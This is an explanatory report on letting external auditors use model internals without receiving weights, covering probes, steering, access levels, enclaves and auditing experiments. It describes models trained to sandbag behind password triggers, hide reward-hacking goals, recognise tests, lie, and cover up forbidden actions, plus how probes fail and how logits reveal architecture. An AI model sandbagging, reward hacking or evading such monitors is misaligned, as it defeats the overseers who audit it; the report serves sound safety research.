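# Giving External Auditors Access to Model Internals Without Releasing Weights

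## What are a model's internals, and why are they kept closed?

An external AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system by people who do not work for its developer, the company that trains the system and holds its files. The auditor may be a government institute, a non-profit or a private firm. Much of the literature uses "evaluator" or "assessor" for the same role. Auditors look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and they check the developer's claims about the system.

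Most of the systems at issue are large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text. A model's behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets through training. Anyone who has the weights and the matching code can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, but the developers of the strongest models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep theirs secret and sell access to the models as a service. Customers send in text and get text back.

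*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reports that, as far as the public knew in early 2024, outside audits of the leading closed models had mainly studied inputs and outputs. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) found that much evaluation research of the time needed only the ability to draw samples from a model, but warned that this might not hold for later models. Other checks need the numbers that a model computes on the way to its answer, which a text-in, text-out service does not show.

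### One sentence through a model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the company, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly completes it with "Austin".

Software first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, so the vector at the final "is" can draw on "Dallas" and "capital". A second step then processes the vector at each position separately. Both steps mostly multiply vectors by large tables of numbers called weights, which stay the same for every sentence. The vectors themselves are called activations. They vary with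 the sentence and are lost after the computation unless someone records them.

After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more table and gets a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula named softmax turns the logits z into output probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n))

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only three tokens and assigns "Austin" a logit of 5, "Houston" 3 and "Sacramento" 1. The probabilities are then about 87, 12 and 2 percent. The service picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. An ordinary user sees only the chosen tokens.

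The remaining quantity is the gradient, which measures how much a chosen result would change if each of the numbers that went into it changed slightly. Suppose the result is the loss −ln p(Austin), which is small when the model gives "Austin" a high probability. In the toy example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the three logits is −0.13, +0.12 and +0.02, so raising the logit for "Austin" lowers the loss and raising either of the others increases it. Applying the chain rule backwards through the layers gives a gradient for every activation, weight and input vector. Developers train models by computing gradients over enormous amounts of text and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

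Training sets a model's weights, so nobody can read its methods from them as one reads a program. Anthropic's researchers write in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the strategies a model learns in training are inscrutable even to its developers. An auditor who has the weights therefore also needs tools that turn internal numbers into evidence.

### What an auditor does with the internals

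The simplest such tool is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations. To build a lie detector, for instance, an auditor collects honest replies and lies, runs each through the model and stores its activation vector h at some layer. The auditor then fits a vector w and an offset b so that σ(w·h + b) is near 1 for lies and near 0 for honest replies, where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. To check whether the probe works on new cases, the auditor tests it on texts that were not used to fit it.

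Casper and colleagues give an example where a probe could support a conclusion that is hard to reach from outside. An auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics, and who sees only outputs, can only collect conversations in which no pandering appears. But if no classifier can predict from the model's activations whether the user seemed conservative or liberal, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. This inference could be wrong, because a probe may miss the information if it was trained on the wrong layer or is too simple. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

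Steering helps with that second weakness. The auditor changes activations while the model is running and watches how the output changes. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model answered the Dallas question in two steps, first from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They suppressed the pattern of activity that represented Texas and activated one for California, which they had found with a matching sentence about Oakland. The model then produced "Sacramento". The Texas step had evidently contributed to the original answer, although they also found a more direct "shortcut" from Dallas to Austin alongside it.

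This experiment required more than read and write access to activations. To find the patterns, the team trained a second, more interpretable model with 30 million components to imitate part of the first. Even with this tool, they report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An outsider repeating the work on a closed model would have to borrow such a tool from the developer or collect a great many activations to train one.

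Gradients let an auditor search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, rather than guess at prompts. The auditor computes which change to the input would most increase the chance of a forbidden answer, makes the change and repeats. This works best on images, because pixels vary smoothly. Words don't, so attacks on language models need workarounds. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on new examples. Developers use it to suppress harmful abilities, and an auditor can use it to test whether those abilities remain. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training.

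Later sections take up how much these methods add to ordinary testing.

### Degrees of access

The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as output probabilities. White-box access covers all of the model's weights, activations and gradients, and allows fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data, source code and the developer's own test results.

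*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turns these categories into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level specifies a depth of model access, an amount of information and a length of time, and includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | Example of a check |
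|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query the model before release, including versions without refusal training; read its written reasoning; switch safety filters off | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, list of safeguards; at least 20 business days | Put hazardous biology questions to a version that does not refuse, and read the reasoning to tell inability from reluctance |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune on the auditor's own data; change how the model picks tokens; see log-probabilities and safety-filter responses | Detailed description of the developer's test methods; at least 20 business days | Fine-tune on examples of a dangerous task and see whether the ability surfaces |
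| AL3 (white-box) | Read and change activations; compute gradients; fine-tune toward an objective of the auditor's choosing | Full internal test reports, breakdown of the training data; more than 20 business days | Run a probe for sandbagging, that is, deliberately doing badly on a test |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for step changes or for cases where the decision to release depends on the audit. They think developers can clearly provide AL2 today. In practice, outside evaluators have had less time than even AL1 calls for. Those who evaluated Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models released in 2025, had about a week.

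The boundaries between black-, grey- and white-box access are loose. Charnock and colleagues define viewing activations as grey-box but list activations only under AL3. They also classify fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box, whereas Casper and colleagues treat all fine-tuning as white-box. Calling an audit "grey-box" is therefore not very informative without a list of the operations the auditor could perform. It is safest to read a request to run probes as a request for AL3.

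It is also unclear how often anyone outside a company has had that much access. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. In November, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Double Blind Evals* that many evaluators do receive direct access to weights for high-stakes work, including activation probing, but that those who get it tend to have deep relationships with the developer, for example as employees. The two accounts are compatible if most of these evaluators are insiders.

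### Access without possession

Handing over the weights is a drastic way to give an auditor access to a model's internals. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes two problems with sharing information that apply here. The copy problem is that once someone has a piece of information, no technical limit stops them from using it differently or passing it on. The developer can seek penalties for a leak under a contract, but that won't recover the file. The bundling problem is that sharing one piece of information can mean revealing others with it. For example, a barman checking a customer's age on a driving licence also sees their height and eye colour. Weights are an extreme case, because an auditor who may want to know one thing about the model would receive the whole model.

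But a model is a tool as well as a piece of information, and people can use a tool that they do not own. Shevlane (2022) built on this point in *Structured access*, which gave the idea its name. Under structured access, the developer lets others use a model without giving them a copy, limits what they may do with it, and has safeguards to stop them getting around those limits. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a short introduction to the idea from GovAI, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which researchers could use through an online interface without downloading it. The principle extends to internals. In Shevlane's account, a researcher could upload an interpretability tool, and the developer would run it on the model and send back the results.

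An auditor can use a model's internals without possessing them. Suppose the activation vector at the layer of interest has 8,000 numbers. A probe for that layer is then a list of 8,001 numbers, which the auditor can send to the developer. If the developer runs the probe once on each text, the auditor gets back one score per text. If the auditor runs the probe on their own machine instead, the developer has to send them 8,000 numbers for every token examined. The auditor receives no weights in either case, but the second arrangement reveals far more.

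Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets an auditor run any white-box procedure indirectly but not copy the weights. They write that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm, but that some quantities other than weights might allow someone to reconstruct the weights. To keep the model secret, the developer therefore has to check what the auditor's results reveal, as well as keep the weights file in-house.

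### What each side wants to keep secret

The weights are the most valuable thing a developer has to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, early 2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. Theft would also be a safety problem, since a thief could run the model without any safeguards. Developers also guard their training methods and the model's architecture (the number, size and type of its layers), because a competitor who learned of an improvement could get the same performance with less computing power. The code that serves the model to users can also contain trade secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to have deep access to non-public information, but accepts that much of this secrecy is legitimate.

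Auditors also have material to keep secret. A later model can score well on a test because the questions were in its training data. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of the 31 models it covered. Some tests also contain dangerous material, for instance on cyberattacks. And a developer who knows how a test works can tune the model to pass it. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars carried software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. Similarly, a developer who had a copy of a probe could train the model until the probe stopped firing, whether or not the behaviour behind it had changed.

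Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict with sets. P_D is what the developer wants to keep private, and R_D is what the developer requires. P_A and R_A are what the auditor wants to keep private and what the auditor requires. There is a privacy problem if P_D and R_A overlap, and a mutual one if P_A and R_D overlap too. P_D and R_A overlap because both include activations and architectural details. P_A and R_D can overlap on the auditor's test questions. The developer has no direct need to read them, but it needs assurance that the auditor is staying within the agreed limits, and the natural way to get that is to watch everything the auditor does, including the test questions.

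Not everyone thinks auditors should work unobserved. After one early audit, Anthropic staff said they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known more about the auditors' approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that a developer can provide most of that help by giving the auditor more access to the model and more information about it, and that independence is worth having even if auditors rediscover some known facts. This seems right for ordinary question-and-answer tests, but it is harder to defend for work on internals, where an auditor may need the developer's engineers just to learn which layer is which.

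Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, describes the ideal as "double-blindness", in which the auditor cannot access the model's weights and the developer cannot tell exactly which tests the auditor ran. It also reports a gap between the secure arrangements that are possible and those anyone has put into practice.

Auditors could get access without the weights being released in three main ways. First, they can work on the developer's premises and machines. Brundage and colleagues propose showing some material only there, to part of the audit team, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Second, auditors can send code for the developer to run on the real model, and the developer returns only the results. This keeps the weights with the developer, but the developer can usually read the code. Third, both sides can load their secrets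 into an enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August 2026 that Google had tested one of its smaller Gemini models this way. The pilot was a black-box test that ran outside organisations' confidential test prompts through the model.

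## What can an auditor learn from the inside that testing from outside misses?

The Gemini pilot covered only the model's outputs, and some in the industry have argued that outputs are enough. While lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input/output testing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, and their 2024 paper is the usual starting point for the argument that outputs are not enough.

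One argument for access to internals is that an outside auditor can't try every possible input and has to guess which ones matter. Testing can prove that a failure exists, but even a thousand harmless replies can't rule one out. Testers are especially likely to miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on some bad behaviour, because the trigger can be a string that nobody would think to type. They also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. Asking the model for its reasons helps little, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached their answers.

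Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks already rely on white-box access to a different model. Researchers computed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using gradients from an open model, then tried them on the closed ones. An auditor with inside access could also attack the activations directly, changing them until the model misbehaves, without first finding a text that has the same effect. And an auditor who understood the mechanism behind a behaviour would have some evidence that a failure is absent, which no finite set of queries can provide without further assumptions.

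Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, add that a model's behaviour varies with the product around it. They expect internals to reveal harmful capabilities whatever the setting, whereas an outside test covers only the settings the tester tried. They seem too hopeful, because activations also vary with the input, so an auditor who reads them still has to choose the right inputs.

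Casper and colleagues surveyed methods but did not measure how much inside access improves an audit. They also concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that thorough analysis of a network's workings had not yet scaled beyond simple tasks. Measurements came later, mostly from experiments in which researchers planted a flaw in a model and had others look for it.

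### Auditing games

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue and conceal a reward-hacking objective. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, without doing the task as intended. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that access to the weights and training data led to the objective, while the team that had only an API, the interface through which customers send text to a model, did not find it.

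This result supports Casper and colleagues, but it rests on one model and one outside team. Access to the weights also came together with access to the training data, so the result can't show how much the internals helped. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that AI agents later took on the same challenge and also uncovered the hidden goal. In one run, the output of an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then tested the model to check.

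The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, set the harder problem of finding models that sandbag. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two sandbaggers and three benign ones, for a blue team to tell apart. The sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The red team had trained them to imitate a much weaker Llama model unless the input contained a password. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, while Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. Oak's "password" was a change in the indentation of the text describing its tools. The red team also trained harmless quirks into some of the models, such as overusing double negatives, to make the evidence harder to interpret.

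In the first phase the blue team had the weights and 160 person-hours, but the rules barred it from training the models or using gradients. It classified one model out of five correctly. It suspected all three benign models and said it was confident that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy.

Yet the probes had pointed to Cedar, whose scores were more consistently high across the evaluations than any other model's. The blue team had trained the probes on statements that each model processed under instructions to be honest or dishonest. The team gave more weight to its transcripts and prompting experiments because it couldn't be sure what the probes had learned to detect. Double negatives triggered them in Oak and in Baobab, a benign model. Maple, another benign model, looked suspicious only because the team had used a small set of chats as its baseline, and the effect vanished when Taylor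 and colleagues later used a larger set. On Oak, the final-layer probe failed the team's own validation check. Even on Cedar, the probes tended to give higher deception scores to the tic-tac-toe games it played correctly than to the ones it blundered on purpose.

Fine-tuning did better. In the second phase, the blue team trained models on one correct answer to a test question and measured how much their scores rose. Cedar's rose sharply across evaluations, and the team reversed its verdict. It still classified only two models correctly, partly because it ran out of time. Later analysis showed that training on a single worked example would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points. But Baobab, a benign model, also gained 10 points on a hard science test, which kept the team suspicious of it. One-example training is therefore better at removing sandbagging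 than at proving it. The method doesn't require the auditor to see activations, so a developer could offer it as a service.

The game provides limited evidence about probes for two reasons. The red team could optimise its models against black-box detection but not against white-box detectors, which favours the probes in the comparison. Taylor and colleagues also could not estimate detection rates, because the game had only one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round.

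Measuring success rates requires many more models and an investigator that can start afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Their investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In each run, it could chat with the target and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. They ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

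With chat alone, the agent named the hidden behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised that to 58.0 percent. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone. Steering the target towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3 percent, because steered models often reported faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads.

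The internals still often contained the clue. One target hard-coded answers to programming tests. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents improve. They also warn that their targets may be easier to audit than a model whose faults emerged diffusely in training. The best-performing black-box tool needs the model to continue raw text, which matters for access policy because an ordinary chat service may not offer that.

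*How to train your model organism* (2026) helps explain when outside testing works. In a set of models with planted biases, how often an AI auditor succeeded with black-box tools correlated at 0.79 with how often the model stated its bias. Inside access should therefore matter most for models that rarely state their biases, but the white-box tools in *AuditBench* did worst on such models.

### Access against data and computing power

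In a game between teams, the effect of access is hard to separate from the effects of skill, time and the number of queries. Goyal and colleagues separated some of these by varying three resources together: model access, data (the number of queries) and compute (the size of the auditor's own analysis model). They call this model a probe, which is broader than the usual meaning because the model may see only outputs.

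In their method, a researcher picks a property to audit and a score for how well the audit went. For each combination of access ℓ, queries n and probe size p, the researcher trains probes using only those resources and tests them on fresh cases. The best score across probe designs is P(ℓ, n, p). Joining the combinations with equal P gives level curves, like contour lines on a map. If one curve passes through both "much access, few queries" and "little access, many queries", an auditor can substitute one for the other. If extra access doesn't change the score, it doesn't help with that task. P is a lower bound on the achievable score, because an untried method might do better with the same resources.

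They applied this to three tasks and trained each probe 64 times per combination, to separate real effects from chance.

| Task | Audit question | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Manipulation | Is this the model's real response to the query, or its response to another input? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
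| Lies | Is this reply a lie? | Four open-weight language models, 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

**Fairness.** The quantity to estimate is the gap

Δ = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

If a model gives one group an average score of 0.62 and the other 0.47, the gap is 0.15. More queries cut the average error in estimating this gap by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

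The precision of this audit depends on the number of queries. Suppose predictions within each group have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the auditor compares the averages of two equal groups. The standard error of the gap is then 2 × 0.3 / √n, where n is the total number of queries. That is 0.30 with 4 queries and 0.06 with 100. With enough queries, the auditor can do this audit from the outputs alone.

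**Manipulation.** The developer cheats by returning the model's response to a different input. For example, when the auditor asks about a loan applicant whom the model would reject, the developer returns the response for a similar applicant whom the model accepts. In the experiment, the substitute was the closest available input with the opposite prediction and about the same confidence.

Goyal and colleagues score this task by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random manipulated response above a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only the yes-or-no prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters it had. On average, the logit added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05, bringing the score to roughly 0.69. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains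 traces of which applicant the model actually processed. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but making the probe larger rarely helped beyond the smallest sizes.

Access was decisive, but even with full access, detection was far from certain on average. The setup also assumes a developer who cheats with fairly little effort, swapping the input and passing on whatever the model then computes. A developer willing to fabricate activations would be harder to catch, although Goyal and colleagues note that faking many layers consistently is harder than faking one answer.

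**Lies.** The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest replies. The probes were trained on replies to true-or-false questions, which the model gave under a hidden instruction either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The auditor's probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. Further levels of access added a summary of the reply's log-probabilities, then activations from six depths of the network, starting with the one nearest the output.

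Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly higher than the 0.90 scored by an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. An auditor with one layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

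The averages hide large differences between models. With only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral, whose score kept improving with deeper layers. A rule about necessary access based on tests of one model could therefore be wrong for another. Still, if one layer usually provides most of the gain, an auditor can ask for much less than all the internals. In this experiment, each layer supplied one vector per reply, averaged over the reply's tokens and compressed to 256 numbers.

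However, the comparison probably overstates the advantage of inside access, because the text-only probe used little more than compressed word counts. A capable language model given the same question could check whether the answer was true, which would expose many of these lies from outside.

Some of these findings carry over to frontier models better than others. The small classifiers take five input numbers and have 865 parameters each, so we can infer little about a large language model from the size of their gains. The reasons behind the results are more likely to carry over. A fairness gap is a property of outputs at any scale, and an auditor can't tell from a bare "yes" which input produced it. Open-weight language models are more like frontier models. They have layers and activations of the same general kind, and researchers can vary access to them freely, which nobody outside can do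 with a closed model. But the models in the benchmark's training set lied because a prompt told them to, so they can't show a frontier model's own reasons for deceiving an auditor, if it has any.

### Lies the probe has not seen

Goyal and colleagues ran the trained probes, unchanged, on three other parts of Liars' Bench, where models lie for different reasons. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of these parts, user pressure over possible harm leads models to choose a different answer from the one they give under neutral conditions. There the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than chance.

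For that type of lie, the probes did best when Goyal and colleagues gave them only the log-probabilities, and did worse as the team added activations from hidden layers. More training data also tended to lower the score on new lies, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. Overfitting is a plausible explanation. Activations contain a great deal of information about the particular situation, including traces of an instruction to deceive, which gives a probe more chances to learn the wrong features.

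Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models in seven datasets. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes the datasets as organised by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. Detectors fail mainly when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie. In one dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous science question. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that a language model acting as judge was the strongest detector overall but could not catch these denials, because whether they are lies depends on what the model knows. General-purpose probes also failed on them, and only a probe trained on the benchmark itself worked.

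So the activations contained usable information that the text lacked, which supports the case for looking inside. But the researchers needed labelled examples of that specific kind of lie to find it, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model won't have them.

AISI researchers raised the further problem that some of the models in these experiments may not be lying. A model trained to say the sky is green may believe it, or may have learned the phrase as a reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could check. One acted as if the user were a woman but denied knowing the user's sex when asked. When translating an English sentence into French, it used the feminine forms, which suggests that it held the belief and had not just learned to deny it.

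Cooney and colleagues measured detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so chance is 0.5. A standard deception probe scored 0.85 on models prompted to lie and 0.52 on models trained to lie. On the same comparison, a new probe that reads the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the tested model's written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars, but that score is partly an artefact, because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

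Part of the drop comes from the alarm threshold, which was set on ordinary chats and suited the new models badly. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained liars, meaning they ranked lies above honest replies more often than not. A threshold problem also affected an influential earlier result. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that a probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the calibration code, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2 percent. Auditors who report a probe result should therefore say how they set the threshold and on what data.

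Deception probes can also raise false alarms. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes earlier tests in which they often flagged fiction and role-play, as if they had learned to separate creative from factual writing. Goyal and colleagues also report that, in a benchmark by Avi Parrack and colleagues, white-box deception probes only weakly outperformed black-box methods.

Probes detected prompted lies better as capability increased across the 31 open-weight models that Cooney and colleagues tested, the largest of which had a trillion parameters. *Telling FIBS* (2026) argues that most earlier work used simple probes and a narrow range of deception. With more flexible probes and a much more varied set of falsehoods, it reports effective detection of sabotage and of deception that the model never put into words. It also calls the results of direct comparisons between probes and black-box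 monitors mixed, because probes matched or beat the monitors on several tasks but white-box methods failed to help the auditing agent in *AuditBench*.

Cooney and colleagues judge it plausible that lie detectors can add something to a wider set of auditing tools. They think detectors are far from being able to support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that, with at least 95 percent probability, it does not believe it has goal G. Even that claim would not rule out the goal itself, since a model may have a goal without being aware enough of it to report it.

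### When outputs become less informative

If outside testing is getting worse, inside access doesn't have to be very reliable to be worth having. One reason to expect outside testing to get worse is that a model may be able to tell a test from real use and behave better in tests. Its good answers would then be weak evidence of how it will behave with customers. More queries don't solve this, because each of them is also a test. An auditor with white-box access can instead find the internal signal for "this is a test", suppress it by steering, and see whether the behaviour changes. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind named Anthropic's study of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of the cases that had shaped his view of how to do interpretability.

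In September 2026, Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, published *Models know when they're reward hacking*. It reports tests of three of the most capable open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for AI agents. Between 50 and 96 percent of the runs involved reward hacking. In some of these runs, the model recognised that it was being evaluated and reasoned about hidden tests. In others, it copied a solution from memory after being told to work the problem out.

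To find an internal signal for this, the researchers used simple synthetic code examples. They averaged the activations for the examples with hacking, did the same for those without, and subtracted one average from the other:

d = mean(h with hacking) − mean(h without hacking)

The result is a direction in activation space. To see what it represented, researchers looked for internet passages that activated it strongly. One described manufacturers who design computers to be fast mainly during speed tests, a human form of reward hacking. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases missed by language models reading the agent's written reasoning, and that the probes generalised well beyond their training data. Running a second language model over every transcript is also slow and expensive, whereas a probe can work in real time.

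This is stronger evidence for probes than most of the work on lies, since it comes from behaviour that the researchers had not planted, but it comes from a vendor. Reward hacking may also be an easier target than lying, because a copied solution or a rigged test can leave a trace that people can use to check whether the probe was right, while a belief leaves no such trace.

Auditors who test a model from outside may lose the evidence that its written reasoning provides. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team expects black-box monitoring to get worse as models do more of their thinking without writing it out. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6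 Sol's. Investigations of recent incidents, including attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions, often depended on working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

Partly for these reasons, the team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards work that can help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. His team has the weights, the training data and the engineers who built the model. An outside auditor with a few weeks and a probe built by someone else is unlikely to do better. The auditor should investigate if the probe raises an alarm, but should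 treat the lack of an alarm as only weak evidence that the model is safe.

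## What could leak if auditors see internals but not weights?

Goyal and colleagues say that companies resist requests for access to internals because access could expose trade secrets and personal information. An arrangement that protects the weights may not protect this other information.

| What could leak | Who would want it | Access that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Rival developers, states, criminals who want the model without its safeguards | The files themselves; indirectly, full output scores, gradients, or activations from both sides of a layer |
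| Architecture and training methods | Rival developers | Output scores and activations (for the architecture); internal documents and source code (for both) |
| Dangerous knowledge | People planning an attack | Versions that do not refuse; switched-off filters; fine-tuning |
| Memorised private data | Fraudsters, stalkers, parties to copyright lawsuits | Ordinary queries; output scores can help |

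Any of this could leak even if the auditor is honest. Tlaie and Farrell warn that hackers, including those working for states, could attack a remote evaluation to steal the model or other data. The developer therefore has to consider what a thief could collect through the auditor's account.

Developers will find it hard to avoid revealing some of the architecture. The length of an activation vector is the model's width, so anyone who receives one raw vector knows the width. Anyone who can pick a layer by number soon learns how many layers there are. Training methods are not as obvious from activations and are more likely to leak through documents, such as the breakdown of the training data that Charnock and colleagues include in AL3.

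Dangerous knowledge can leak without any access to internals. At AL1, with refusals and filters removed, the auditor may obtain instructions that no customer could get. Deeper access adds other ways to get the same answers. Fine-tuning can undo safety training, and an auditor who can change activations might suppress refusals much as Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a model's representation of Texas. A single usable answer could do harm, so capping the number of queries gives little protection.

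Ordinary users can already extract memorised data from models. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that recovered gigabytes of verbatim training text from production systems, including ChatGPT, and earlier attacks that recovered personal information. Models memorise more when they are larger and when text is repeated in their training data. Tlaie and Farrell want outside evaluators to run some of these attacks as privacy tests, for example to check whether a given text was in the training data. An auditor whose tests succeed may end up holding memorised data.

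The text that the model is processing can leak too. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that a model's highest output scores contain details of the input that the question did not ask about. Probes recovered some of these details at better than chance with only the top 20 scores and as few as 100 examples. If an auditor runs checks on real customer conversations, releasing only the scores may not keep the conversations private.

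### What output scores reveal

A model might have a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Its last layer, the table of weights W that produces the scores, then turns 4,096 activations, h, into 100,000 scores, z:

z = W h

Those scores can't vary independently, because they are all computed from so few numbers. Take the three-token vocabulary from the Dallas example, and suppose the model has a width of two. W then has two weights per token. Let these be (2, 1) for "Austin", (1, 1) for "Houston" and (0, 1) for "Sacramento". If the final activations are (2, 1), the scores are 5, 3 and 1, as before. If another prompt gives activations of (−1, 3), the scores are 1, 2 and 3. For every prompt, the scores for "Austin" and "Sacramento" add up to twice the score for "Houston". Someone who sees only the scores can notice this rule and conclude that all three are computed from just two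 numbers.

The same reasoning works at full size. Suppose an observer collects the scores for n prompts as the columns of a table Z, and let the columns of H be the hidden activations behind them. Then

Z = W H

The rank of Z is the number of its columns that are not combinations of the others. It can't exceed the model's width, however many prompts the observer tries. In practice, the observer adds prompts until the rank stops growing, and the value at which it stops is the width. The columns of Z also reveal W, up to a linear transformation. For any invertible square table G,

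W H = (W G)(G⁻¹ H)

so W with activations H and WG with activations G⁻¹H produce identical scores, and the observer can't tell which pair the model uses. Services usually return log-probabilities, which differ from the scores by one constant per prompt. This adds at most one to the rank.

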